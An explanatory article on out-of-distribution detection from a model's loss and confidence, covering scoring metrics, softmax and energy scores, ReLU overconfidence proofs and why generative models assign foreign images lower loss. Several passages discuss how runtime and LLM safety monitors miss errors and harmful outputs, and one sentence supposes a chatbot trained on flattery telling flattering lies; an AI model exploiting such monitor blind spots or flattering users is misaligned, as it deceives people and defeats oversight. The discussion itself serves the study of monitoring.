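# Out-of-distribution detection from a model's own loss and uncertainty, and its limits as a safety signal

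## What out of distribution means and how a detector is scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when an input to a machine-learning model comes from a different source than the model's training data. Models tend to work well on inputs that resemble their training data and can fail on others without warning. For example, a skin-cancer classifier will return a diagnosis for a photograph of a shoe. Developers therefore add a detector, which computes a score for each input and flags the input if the score is too high, so that a person or a backup system can take over. Many detectors compute the score from the model's own loss, the spread of its predictions, or the disagreement among several separately trained copies. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the simplest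 version for neural networks, which flags an input when the classifier assigns a low probability to its most likely class.

One example can illustrate most of the definitions. Developers train a classifier on sharp daylight photographs of cats and dogs, and it can answer only "cat" or "dog". Users then give it a blurred photograph of a cat and photographs of a fox and an airplane.

### The training distribution and departures from it

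The training distribution is the probability distribution over inputs *x* and their right answers *y* from which the training examples are drawn. An input is in-distribution if it comes from that distribution, whether or not it was in the training set, and OOD if it comes from another one. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, assume that training images come from a distribution P and test images from a mixture of P and a different distribution Q. The detector has to decide which of the two each test image came from.

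*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, sets a stricter condition for OOD than Q being distinct from P. Nearly all of Q's probability must lie in regions where P has essentially none. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses two bell curves of standard deviation 1, centred at 0 and 2, as an example of in-distribution and OOD data. This pair fails the stricter condition because the curves overlap substantially. "OOD" describes the distribution an input came from, which the input alone may not reveal. In this example, a value of 1 is equally likely under both curves, so no detector could tell which one it came from.

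The blurred cat is a case of covariate shift, in which the inputs look different but the right answers remain valid. This means p(*x*) changes and p(*y* | *x*) does not. The fox and the airplane are cases of semantic shift, in which no known answer applies to the inputs. A blurred fox would be both, and *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent axes. Most developers would want the classifier to keep answering "cat" for the blurred cat but give no answer for the airplane. Zhang and colleagues even count blurred images of known animals as in-distribution, but the blurred cat is still OOD by the criterion of source, since every training photograph was sharp.

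Within semantic shift, researchers call inputs near-OOD if they resemble the known categories (the fox) and far-OOD if they do not (the airplane). They usually judge resemblance by similarity of meaning. Zhang and colleagues found that criterion too vague for the thousand categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection, so they grouped the out-of-distribution datasets by how hard they were to detect. On their benchmark, near-OOD inputs are therefore harder to detect by definition.

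It is not always clear whether an input is OOD. Suppose the training set has cats on sofas, dogs on sofas and dogs in snow, but no cats in snow. Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, asks whether such a new combination of familiar features should count as OOD even if the model handles it well. There is no agreed answer. Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, warn that because the term is loose, people can believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when they have made it on only one kind. They recommend that researchers state which shift they mean.

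### Surprise, confidence and a threshold

Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to what it then observed. It is also the usual training loss. If the classifier assigned "cat" a probability of 0.9 and the label is "cat", its surprise is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. At a probability of 0.5 the surprise is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6.

Computing a classifier's surprise requires the true label, which isn't available when the classifier is in use. A language model's surprise can be computed without a separate label, because the model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and each prediction can be checked against the next token. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise per token. If three successive tokens had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the average surprise is ln 4 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had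 been one of four equally likely options.

For a classifier, the common substitute is confidence, the probability it assigns to its top answer. Low confidence indicates label uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which of the known answers is right. The cat-dog classifier has to divide a probability of 1 between "cat" and "dog" for every image, so its confidence never falls below 0.5, even when the image shows an airplane.

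Any of these quantities becomes a detector when combined with a threshold λ, so that every input whose score S(*x*) is at least λ is flagged. Below, the score is 1 minus confidence, so a higher score means a more suspicious input.

### Grading the detector

The scores in this table are invented. Twenty photographs come from the training source and five from elsewhere.

| Photographs | Source | Score | Classifier's answer |
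|---|---|---|---|
| 10 clear cats and dogs | training source | 0.01 each | right |
| 5 clear cats and dogs | training source | 0.05 each | right |
| 3 clear cats and dogs | training source | 0.10 each | right |
| Cat half behind a curtain | training source | 0.30 | right |
| Fluffy small dog | training source | 0.40 | wrong ("cat") |
| Airplane | elsewhere | 0.02 | wrong ("dog") |
| Blurred cat | elsewhere | 0.08 | right |
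| Dog at night | elsewhere | 0.15 | right |
| Fox | elsewhere | 0.20 | wrong ("dog") |
| Rabbit | elsewhere | 0.45 | wrong ("cat") |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution one. Pairing each of the five OOD photographs with each of the 20 familiar ones gives 100 pairs. The airplane outscores 10 of the familiar photographs, the blurred cat 15, the night-time dog 18, the fox 18 and the rabbit all 20. The OOD photograph therefore scores higher in 81 of the 100 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.81. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.

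AUROC needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing methods, but a deployed detector needs one. FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. In this example, that means accepting 19 of the 20 in-distribution photographs, which puts the threshold at 0.35. Four of the five OOD photographs score below it, so the FPR@95 is 80%. A detector can have a good AUROC and a poor FPR@95 in real tests too. In one comparison by Liang and colleagues, the confidence baseline had an AUROC of 95.3% but still accepted 34.7% of the OOD images.

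The name is confusing because "false positive" depends on which class is called positive. Liang and colleagues call in-distribution images positive. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical-imaging benchmark, calls OOD images positive but still applies the 95% to the in-distribution data. A reader who interpreted "positive" literally would instead set the threshold to catch 95% of the OOD inputs, then count the familiar ones it flagged. In the table, that threshold catches all five OOD inputs, including the airplane, but also flags 10 of the 20 familiar photographs, so the same scores give a false positive rate of 50% instead of 80%.

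To measure recall at a fixed false positive rate, evaluators first set the detector's threshold to give a false alarm rate that an operator will accept. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) test monitors for language models this way in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They choose the threshold *t* so that P(S(*x*) > *t*) = 0.01 over harmless in-distribution conversations, then report recall, the share of harmful conversations that score above *t*. The 1% limit doesn't apply to harmless out-of-distribution conversations, where the false alarm rate could be higher.

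In the table, a 5% false positive rate on familiar photographs again puts the threshold at 0.35. The detector flags two photographs, the fluffy dog and the rabbit. Its recall on OOD photographs is one in five, and the fluffy dog is a false alarm. The detector could also be scored on how well it catches the classifier's wrong answers. The classifier got both flagged photographs wrong, so by this measure the detector catches two of four errors and raises no false alarms.

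None of these figures reflects how rare OOD inputs are, a weakness that Hendrycks and Gimpel point out for AUROC. Suppose one input in a thousand is OOD, and a detector flags 80% of OOD inputs and 5% of familiar ones. Out of 100,000 inputs, it flags 80 OOD inputs and 4,995 familiar ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct.

### Unfamiliar, unsure, wrong, badly behaved

When a detector fires, it is easy to confuse four questions: whether the input comes from a different distribution, whether the model is unsure, whether its answer is wrong, and whether it is behaving badly, meaning doing something its developers would object to. The answers often agree, but for any two of these questions, either can be yes while the other is no.

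A model can be confident about an unfamiliar input. The airplane in the table is a made-up example, but Hendrycks and Gimpel reported a real one: they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its confidence averaged 91%. A model can also be uncertain about a familiar input. Li and colleagues point out that many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several categories, so more than one label is correct and a classifier should be uncertain.

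A model can also be confident when it is wrong and unsure when it is right. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, Hendrycks and Gimpel's classifier had an average confidence of 80% on the images it got wrong. The half-hidden cat in the table is labeled correctly, but with low confidence. A model can also be right about an unfamiliar input, such as the blurred cat, or wrong about a familiar one, such as the fluffy dog.

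A cat-dog classifier can hardly behave badly, so the remaining cases need a system that talks or acts. Feng and colleagues include harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili, which are unfamiliar to their monitors, and unsafe conversations from the same source as the monitors' training examples, which are familiar. A chatbot that gets a date wrong has made an error but hasn't misbehaved, while one that gives a poisoner accurate instructions has misbehaved. A chatbot may also be uncertain without misbehaving, as when it spreads its probability over several equally decent restaurant tips. If its training rewarded flattery, it may put nearly all its probability on a flattering lie.

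### The case for grading monitors on errors

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022; published at AAAI 2023) argues that a runtime monitor, a component that rejects unsafe predictions while the system is in use, should be judged on how well it catches wrong predictions. The paper defines a model's scope as the set of inputs it answers correctly, and the ideal monitor as one that rejects everything outside that scope. It describes OOD detection as a stand-in for this task, based on the assumption that a model is correct on inputs from its training distribution and wrong on all others.

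They also argue that the boundary of "in-distribution" is arbitrary. When they brightened CIFAR-10 test images in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. The images have clearly changed at the first step, but a monitor that rejected them all would discard mostly correct answers. The same classifier also got 127 of its own 50,000 training images wrong, even though those are as in-distribution as an image can be.

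They then simulated a perfect OOD detector, which was possible because they knew the origin of every image. They counted how many of the classifier's errors it caught across 27 foreign or altered datasets and two network designs. It caught a median of less than 93% of errors on entirely new categories, and did worse on covariate shift and on adversarial images (ones altered to fool the classifier). Ranking six real monitors by OOD detection also gave a different order from ranking them by errors caught.

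The 93% is probably too high, because it depends on how common the foreign images are. Suppose a classifier gets 5% of familiar images wrong and, necessarily, every image of a new category. With 10,000 of each, a perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of the 10,500 errors, or 95%. With 10,000 familiar images and only 100 new ones, it catches 100 of 600, or about 17%, because most of the errors are then on familiar images.

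For new categories, the disagreement with OOD researchers is smaller than it sounds, because the classifier cannot be right about an airplane and flagging it is correct on either view. The two sides mainly disagree about altered inputs that the model still handles and familiar inputs that it doesn't. Guérin and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument there, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which studies aircraft landing systems, also treats OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for errors. Grading a detector on the model's errors has drawbacks, though. The scope is specific to one model and changes whenever developers retrain it. Grading on errors also requires labelled examples with a definite right answer, which are available for image classification but often not for open-ended conversation. And a monitor that caught every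 error would still let the poisoner's instructions through, because a correct answer can be bad behaviour.

### Which distribution, for a language model?

Unlike the cat-dog classifier, a language model has at least two training sets. In pretraining, it learns to predict an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. In post-training, its developers adjust it on a far smaller collection of instructions, model answers and human or automated ratings, which gives it most of its conversational style. A prompt can resemble text in the pretraining data but nothing in the post-training data. For example, the web contains plenty of Swahili and fiction about scheming machines, but a particular safety dataset may contain neither.

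Calling a prompt OOD is incomplete without naming the dataset it is OOD relative to. Feng and colleagues name theirs explicitly. They train their monitors on a restricted set of conversations that excludes certain kinds of failure, and concede that not all of the excluded failures are new relative to pretraining. They argue that gaps in the post-training data are the ones that matter for safety, because a monitor learns from post-training which behaviour is acceptable. That is plausible, but it complicates any score based on surprise. The same Swahili sentence could have low perplexity under the pretrained model and much higher perplexity after further training on English conversations alone, because the two scores measure familiarity relative to different training.

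### From surprise to unfamiliarity

Using surprise as a warning relies on a chain of premises:

1. Training makes surprise low on new inputs from the training source.
2. On inputs from other sources, surprise is higher (or confidence lower).
3. The gap is wide enough for one threshold to separate most of the two groups.
4. The data that shaped the model's surprise is the data whose limits the developers care about.
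5. The model's errors and bad behaviour fall mostly on unfamiliar inputs.

The first three would justify reading high surprise as unfamiliarity. The other two are needed before anyone can treat unfamiliarity as a safety signal.

Training acts directly only on premise 1. Premise 2 is a separate empirical claim, which researchers usually expect to hold at first. Hendrycks and Gimpel observed lower confidence on foreign inputs, and Feng and colleagues expect higher perplexity on foreign conversations. For models that assign a probability to the input itself, Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods That ML Researchers Believe About OOD Detection*, call it intuitive to class low-density inputs as OOD, but report that the approach has failed in deep learning. Such a model's probabilities sum to 1 over all possible inputs, so raising the probability of the training data must lower the probability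 of other inputs, though not necessarily the ones that turn up later. A classifier's probabilities instead sum to 1 separately for each photograph, so high confidence on photographs of cats doesn't limit its confidence on photographs of airplanes.

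## A classifier's confidence in its answer

For each class, a classifier computes a raw score called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The last step, a function called softmax, converts the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. Some detectors use the probabilities and others use the logits, and the two kinds can disagree about the same photograph.

### Four scores from one set of logits

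If class *k* has the logit *z*ₖ, softmax gives it the probability

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the classes. Suppose the cat-dog classifier gives a photograph a logit of 4 for "cat" and 0 for "dog". Since exp(4) is about 54.6 and exp(0) is 1, the probability of "cat" is 54.6/55.6, or 0.982. Logits of 10 and 6 give exactly the same probability. Adding 6 to both logits multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(6), which cancels. Softmax therefore keeps the differences between logits and discards their overall level.

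Hendrycks and Gimpel use the largest of these probabilities, called the maximum softmax probability (MSP), as their confidence score. Entropy, −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ, takes every class into account. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes have equal shares. Entropy and MSP rank inputs identically when there are two classes, but they can differ when there are three. For example, the probabilities (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same MSP but entropies of 0.67 and 0.95.

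The other two scores use the logits without softmax. The maximum logit is the largest *z*ₖ. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed the energy score, *E* = −ln Σ exp(*z*ₖ), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. When one logit is much larger than the rest, the log-sum-exp after the minus sign is slightly larger than that logit. A detector treats an input as familiar if its energy is low and suspicious if its energy is high.

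| Logits (cat, dog) | MSP | Entropy | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 0.982 | 0.09 | 4 | −4.02 |
| (10, 6) | 0.982 | 0.09 | 10 | −10.02 |
| (6, 6) | 0.500 | 0.69 | 6 | −6.69 |

A threshold on energy could separate the first two photographs, but no threshold on MSP or entropy could. The third might show a cat and a dog together. Its MSP makes it look the most out-of-distribution of the three, but its energy makes it look more in-distribution than the first.

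ln MSP equals the maximum logit plus the energy. In the first row, that is 4 − 4.018 = −0.018. Liu and colleagues point out that familiar inputs tend to have a higher maximum logit and a lower energy, so these differences partly cancel in MSP. In one of their examples, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 had a confidence of 1.0 on a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 on a photograph of a house number, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Across six foreign datasets, replacing MSP with energy reduced the average FPR@95 from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and AUROC fell on two of the six datasets.

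The training loss depends only on differences between logits, so a network could add 100 to every logit for one photograph, which would change the photograph's energy but not its loss. Liu and colleagues argue that training still lowers the energy of familiar images, because each step raises the right answer's logit and lowers the others, and the right answer's logit dominates the sum. This is a plausible tendency, but the loss doesn't guarantee it.

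Results for the maximum logit are also mixed. *VOLTA* (2026) cites a 2019 finding that the maximum logit consistently beat MSP on large-scale problems. Li and colleagues tested both scores on a ResNet-50, a common image network, trained on ImageNet. Switching from MSP to the maximum logit reduced the FPR@95 from 66% to 54% on photographs of textures, but raised it from 77% to 80% on ImageNet-OOD, which contains photographs of things outside ImageNet's thousand categories.

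### Why low confidence often marks a foreign input

The last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of features, which are the numbers in the layer before it. Training shapes the features so that photographs of cats strongly activate the ones with large weights for "cat". A photograph that contains little of what these features respond to should activate them weakly, which leaves the logits close together and the probabilities spread out. If the logits (4, 0) shrink by half to (2, 0), confidence falls from 0.982 to 0.88. *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026) summarises 2021 work by Pearce and colleagues that supports this explanation by reporting that activations tend to be smaller on OOD inputs.

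More accurate classifiers also tend to have more informative confidence. Li and colleagues compared 54 ImageNet models and found that the AUROC of MSP rose almost linearly with accuracy among the weaker models. Above about 75% accuracy, the pretraining data mattered more. Some of the best models had been pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet from which ImageNet-OOD takes its pictures, so those pictures were not out-of-distribution for them.

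Rounding can hide some of the information in MSP. In 32-bit arithmetic, logit gaps of 20 and 30 both produce a confidence of exactly 1.0, so a detector that uses MSP cannot rank the two inputs. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) recommends computing softmax in 64-bit precision, because otherwise researchers may compare new methods with a needlessly weak baseline.

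### Doubt about the label and doubt about the source

Li and colleagues argue that all of these scores are wrong for the task, because they measure uncertainty about the label and not whether the photograph came from a different source than the training data. The cat-dog classifier's training rewards only features that help to tell cats from dogs, whether or not they help to detect photographs from other sources. Suppose the classifier learned that pointed outlines mean "cat", because only cats had pointed ears in its training photographs. An airplane with pointed wings could then get a high logit for "cat" and a low one for "dog".

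A small network trained to distinguish cars from trucks confidently classified photographs of dogs as trucks. Its confidence scores for the dogs had almost the same distribution as its scores for real trucks, so no confidence threshold could have separated the two groups.

Li and colleagues also measured how much this mismatch hurts detection on standard datasets. They used human annotations to find ambiguous ImageNet photographs, those with more than one applicable label, and compared them with images from ImageNet-OOD. The AUROC was only about 0.6, meaning that the detector rated the ImageNet-OOD image as more suspicious in about six out of ten pairs. Using energy as the score did not help with the ambiguous photographs, although it did in the table's third row. Because these photographs were chosen for their ambiguity, the 0.6 figure does not apply to ImageNet as a whole.

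One study tested 14 models trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet to see how often they confidently misread images from three foreign datasets, which were ImageNet-OOD, textures, and photographs of plants and animals. The average FPR@95 was 66.5% for MSP and over 60% for the maximum logit, energy and entropy. Photographs of striped textures were especially hard, with every score performing at about chance.

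A score with no relation to the source would have an FPR@95 of 95%, because it would accept foreign images at the same rate as familiar ones. At 66.5%, MSP carries some information, but a system using it would still accept about two in three foreign images. Larger models did better but still accepted many foreign images. On ImageNet-OOD, the FPR@95 of MSP was 83% for a small ResNet-18 and 56% for a very large network pretrained on internet images.

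Li and colleagues found the same problem in text. They tested a version of the language model BART that was trained on the Multi-NLI dataset to decide whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The model was 96.3% accurate on familiar pairs. On SNLI, a similar dataset drawn entirely from image captions, the FPR@95 was between 95.0% and 95.7% for all four scores, which is no better than chance. On QNLI, which comes from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, they report a figure above 92% in their discussion but values from 82.6% to 88.4% in their table.

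The SNLI result is less damaging than it looks. SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI, so this is a covariate shift and the classifier can still give the right answer. If it answers most of the caption pairs correctly, its users would want the detector to accept them. The confident misclassifications of dogs are more worrying, because that classifier had no correct label to choose.

Flaws in the benchmarks can also make detectors look worse than they are. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that one widely used near-OOD detection test included a class from the training data in its "OOD" set. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper still accepts the argument of Li and colleagues, who tested on other datasets, and describes the two findings as reinforcing each other.

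*Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) draws the same distinction for a different purpose. It treats where an input came from and how uncertain its label is as independent questions, and therefore rejects OOD detection as a test of how good a model's uncertainty estimates are.

### Why ReLU networks can stay confident far from the data

One might at least expect confidence to fall once an input is extreme enough. For a large class of networks, the opposite happens. A ReLU is a unit that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0, and many networks consist of layers of weighted sums with ReLUs in between. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the confidence of such a network approaches 1 along almost every straight line leading away from the origin,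 the input whose values are all 0. The proof goes as follows:

1. For a given input, each ReLU is either on (passing its number through) or off. While the pattern of on and off stays the same, the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant, *Vx* + *a*. The matrix *V* has one row for each class.
2. There are finitely many on-off patterns, so they divide the space of inputs into finitely many regions. Each region is convex, which means that a straight line between two of its points never leaves it.
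3. Multiply an input *x* by a growing number α, so that it moves outward in a straight line. The line cannot leave a convex region and later return to it. Since there are only finitely many regions, the line eventually enters one that it never leaves.
4. In that last region the logits are α*Vx* + *a*, so each one rises or falls at a constant rate. The class with the highest rate pulls further and further ahead.
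5. Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, so that class's probability approaches 1.

Suppose that in the last region the logit for "cat" is 0.5α + 1 and the logit for "dog" is 0.3α + 2. At α = 1, the classifier predicts "dog" with a confidence of 0.69, and at α = 5 the two are tied. It predicts "cat" with a confidence of 0.95 at α = 20 and 0.9999 at α = 50. Energy also fails in this example, because it falls from −2.7 at α = 1 to −26 at α = 50, making the input look more familiar the further out it goes. Energy would flag the input only along lines on which every logit eventually falls.

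The theorem requires that no two rows of *V* are identical, because two classes with identical rows could stay tied however large the input grows. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a normally trained network. The words "almost every" exclude the rare directions in which the leading classes tie. More importantly, the theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit. Multiplying an image by α makes it brighter, and its pixels soon reach their maximum value, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs.

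ReLU networks are overconfident far from their training data because their logits keep growing linearly there. Softmax alone doesn't cause this. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, whose logits depend on the distance to stored training examples. These logits fade to zero far from all of the examples, so the network gives each of *K* classes a probability close to 1/*K*.

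In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2021) adapted the setting to tables of measurements, such as patient records. They let one input value grow while the others stay fixed, as if one laboratory reading were far outside the normal range. If *V* has no zero entries in the last region, the predicted probabilities stop responding to further changes in the input. To show that confidence approaches 1, they also assume that the column of *V* for the growing value has no repeated entries, so that every class responds to it at a different rate.

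They extended the first result to entropy and to two measures of disagreement among several networks (covered in its own section below). All of these settle at a fixed level as the reading grows. This part of the theorem therefore rules out a detector whose score keeps rising as an input becomes more extreme, but it doesn't prove overconfidence, because the fixed level need not be low.

The assumption about zero entries fails when the boundary between two classes runs parallel to the direction of growth. In a two-dimensional illustration by Ulmer and Cinà, this failure affected about 6% of the plotted points. Their proof does not cover discrete inputs such as words, and they left open whether it extends to GELU, a smoothed version of the ReLU that many language models use.

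Neither theorem explains the 66.5% that Li and colleagues measured, because photographs of textures and animals have bounded pixel values and are far from the limit used in the proofs. The proofs show that the design of these networks does not itself make confidence fall with distance from the data, so any such fall comes from what the network learned.

### The defence of simple scores

One defence of these scores is their performance. Even Li and colleagues write that simple methods such as MSP tend to match the best available, including on the more sophisticated benchmarks. A stronger defence is that flagging likely errors is more useful than detecting out-of-distribution inputs, as Guérin and colleagues argued for monitors in general. Label uncertainty is close to the right quantity for flagging errors, because a classifier that gives two labels similar probabilities has a good chance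 of picking the wrong one.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) compared methods from several research fields on this task, with test data that included a range of realistic shifts. None of the prevalent methods beat a softmax baseline across the whole range. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) still describes MSP as a strong baseline that elaborate alternatives rarely outperform at detecting errors. *VOLTA* adds that many methods which improve on MSP at OOD detection get worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

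Whether a false alarm counts as a failure can depend on what the detector is for. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) studied classifiers trained on partly mislabelled data. About 93% of their mistakes on familiar images had below-median confidence, and the energy scores of these mistakes overlapped with those of unfamiliar images. The paper treats the overlap as a defect because the detector confuses unresolved mistakes with new kinds of input. But a hospital that sends every flagged scan to a radiologist would probably want both flagged.

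Some developers need to know whether an input is foreign or ambiguous, because the remedies differ. A foreign input may require new training data or a new category, while an ambiguous one may need a second opinion. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends two scores with separate thresholds, one for foreign inputs and one for likely errors. In its experiments, training with CutMix, which pastes patches of one image into another, made a classifier better at detecting foreign digits but made its confidence worse at ranking its own errors. Adding an OOD score to MSP helped noticeably with far-OOD inputs and only marginally with near-OOD ones.

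One weak point of the defence is errors made with high confidence. Shin and Kim (2026) explain in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* that MSP misses these errors because the classifier compresses all its features into one number. On a network with 768 features, small changes in 767 independent directions leave that number essentially unchanged, so an image can be unusual for its predicted class without any loss of confidence.

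Shin and Kim's remedy is to combine MSP with a second score, based on how far an image's features lie from those of correctly classified training images in the predicted class. Across 385 combinations of network and shifted dataset, the combined score ranked errors at least as well as MSP alone in 382. MSP remains the dominant part of the combination, and the gains are small where MSP already works well. In two versions of the same network, AUROC improved by 0.42 percentage points for the version with the weaker MSP and 0.08 for the version with the stronger. Shin and Kim also found that feature-based methods designed for OOD detection consistently predicted errors less well than MSP when used alone.

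Most of this evidence comes from varied collections of everyday photographs. According to *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), scores that perform well on CIFAR and ImageNet perform less well when all the training images come from a single domain, such as medical scans, satellite images or factory inspection photos. Developers in those fields especially need a working detector, and they cannot assume that a good benchmark result will carry over.

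## The loss of a model that predicts the input itself

A classifier's confidence measures uncertainty about the label, not about where the photograph came from. A deep generative model, which predicts the photograph itself by assigning a probability p(*x*) to the whole input, should do better. Its loss is −log p(*x*), so training directly raises the probability of photographs from the training source. Since the probabilities sum to 1 over all inputs, this leaves less for other inputs, and a high loss looks like evidence that a photograph came from somewhere else. A developer could run such a model alongside the cat-dog classifier and withhold the classifier's answer whenever the loss is too high.

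Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trace this idea to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop, and note that a panel at a machine-learning workshop was still suggesting it in 2017. They tested it on three designs:

- PixelCNN predicts one pixel value at a time from the values before it, much as a language model predicts tokens.
- Glow turns an image into random-looking noise through a series of reversible steps. It computes the image's probability density from the density of the noise and from how much the steps stretch or squeeze the space around the image.
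- A variational autoencoder (VAE) links each image to a compact code and gives only an approximate probability.

The loss of these models is usually given in bits per dimension, which is the loss calculated with base-2 logarithms and divided by the number of pixel values. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 pixel values, each a whole number from 0 to 255. A model that gave all 256 possible values the same probability would have a loss of 8 bits per dimension.

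### House numbers with a lower loss than the training images

Nalisnick and colleagues trained one Glow model on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. They trained another on FashionMNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothing, and tested it on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The table gives the average losses in bits per dimension.

| Glow trained on | Its training images | New images from the same source | Foreign images |
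|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (digits) |

Training lowered the loss on new images from the training source to 3.464 bits per dimension, within 0.1 bits of the loss on the training images. But the loss on foreign images, which showed house numbers, was even lower, at 2.389. Over 3,072 dimensions, this gap comes to about 3,300 bits per image, so the model gives a typical house number a probability about 2^3,300 times that of a typical new photograph from its own training source. A detector that flags high losses would therefore do worse than guessing.

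The whole distribution of losses for the house numbers was lower, so a few odd images didn't cause this. PixelCNN and the VAE showed the same pattern on both pairs of datasets. Glow models trained on celebrity faces or on ImageNet also had lower losses on house numbers than on the kind of images they were trained on. But the effect only runs in one direction, since CIFAR-10 images did not get the lower loss when Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on house numbers.

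They also ruled out several possible causes. The losses never crossed during training, so stopping earlier would not have helped. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models left the gap almost unchanged. They then split Glow's density into the density of the noise and the stretching term. The density of the noise was slightly lower for house numbers, as it should be for unfamiliar images, but the stretching term was much higher and outweighed it. To test whether the stretching term caused the gap, they built a version of Glow in which that term is the same for every image, but house numbers still had the lower loss.

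Images of a single uniform colour had the lowest losses of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model. Plain images are easy to predict, even for a model trained on almost none of them.

### Loss is entropy plus mismatch

The loss on a foreign source has two components. Let *q* be the distribution that the inputs come from and *p* the model's distribution. For any input,

−log p(*x*) = −log q(*x*) + log [q(*x*) / p(*x*)].

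Averaging both sides over inputs from *q* gives

expected loss = H(*q*) + KL(*q*‖*p*).

H(*q*) is the entropy of the source, the lowest average loss that any model could achieve on it. KL(*q*‖*p*), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from using *p* instead of the true distribution *q*. It is zero if the two match and positive otherwise. Only the divergence measures how badly the source fits the model, since the entropy measures how unpredictable the source is and does not depend on the model.

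Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, used this identity to explain the low loss on house numbers. A perfect model of its training source has zero divergence from it, but its loss there still equals the source's entropy. Its loss on another source will be lower whenever that source's entropy and the model's divergence from it add up to less than the training source's entropy.

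A biased coin illustrates this. Suppose a model is trained on tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and it learns that probability exactly. Its loss is −log₂ 0.9, or 0.152 bits, on each head and −log₂ 0.1, or 3.322 bits, on each tail. The table compares this coin with three sources the model was not trained on, in bits per toss.

| Source | Entropy | Divergence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
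| The 90% coin | 0.469 | 0 | 0.469 |
| A fair coin | 1 | 0.737 | 1.737 |
| Heads every time | 0 | 0.152 | 0.152 |
| Nine heads, then a tail, repeating | 0 | 0.469 | 0.469 |

High loss correctly singles out the fair coin, which is less predictable than the training source. The all-heads source has a third of the training data's loss. More data or a bigger network would not help, because the model is already perfect. The repeating pattern has exactly the same loss as the real coin.

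Figures from Nalisnick and colleagues allow a partial check of this explanation on images. A Glow model trained on house numbers had a loss of 2.057 bits per dimension on new house numbers. A model's average loss can't be below the entropy of the source, so the entropy of the house numbers is at most that. The CIFAR-10 model's loss on them was 2.389, so at least 0.332 bits per dimension must be divergence, or about 1,020 bits per image. The CIFAR-10 model therefore fits house numbers very badly, but its total loss on them is still lower than on CIFAR-10 images because those are so much harder to predict.

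Nalisnick and colleagues had earlier given a related explanation based on variance. House numbers and CIFAR-10 images have roughly the same average pixel values, but the house numbers vary less around them. They therefore sit near the middle of the region that the CIFAR-10 images cover, where the density is high. Using an approximation that assumes equal averages, they showed that the fixed-stretch version of Glow should give the house numbers a lower loss than the CIFAR-10 images, whatever its learned parameters. They also confirmed the explanation's prediction that shifting an image's pixels toward mid-grey, which reduces the variance, lowers its loss.

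Foreign inputs can have a lower loss on average without most of them having a lower loss than most familiar ones. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to bound how often a foreign input has the lower loss. For a random foreign input and a random familiar one, let μ be the mean of the familiar input's loss minus the foreign input's, and σ the standard deviation of that difference. If μ is positive, the foreign input has the lower loss with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ². A detector that flags high loss therefore has an AUROC of at most σ²/μ², which is about 0.11 when σ is a third of μ.

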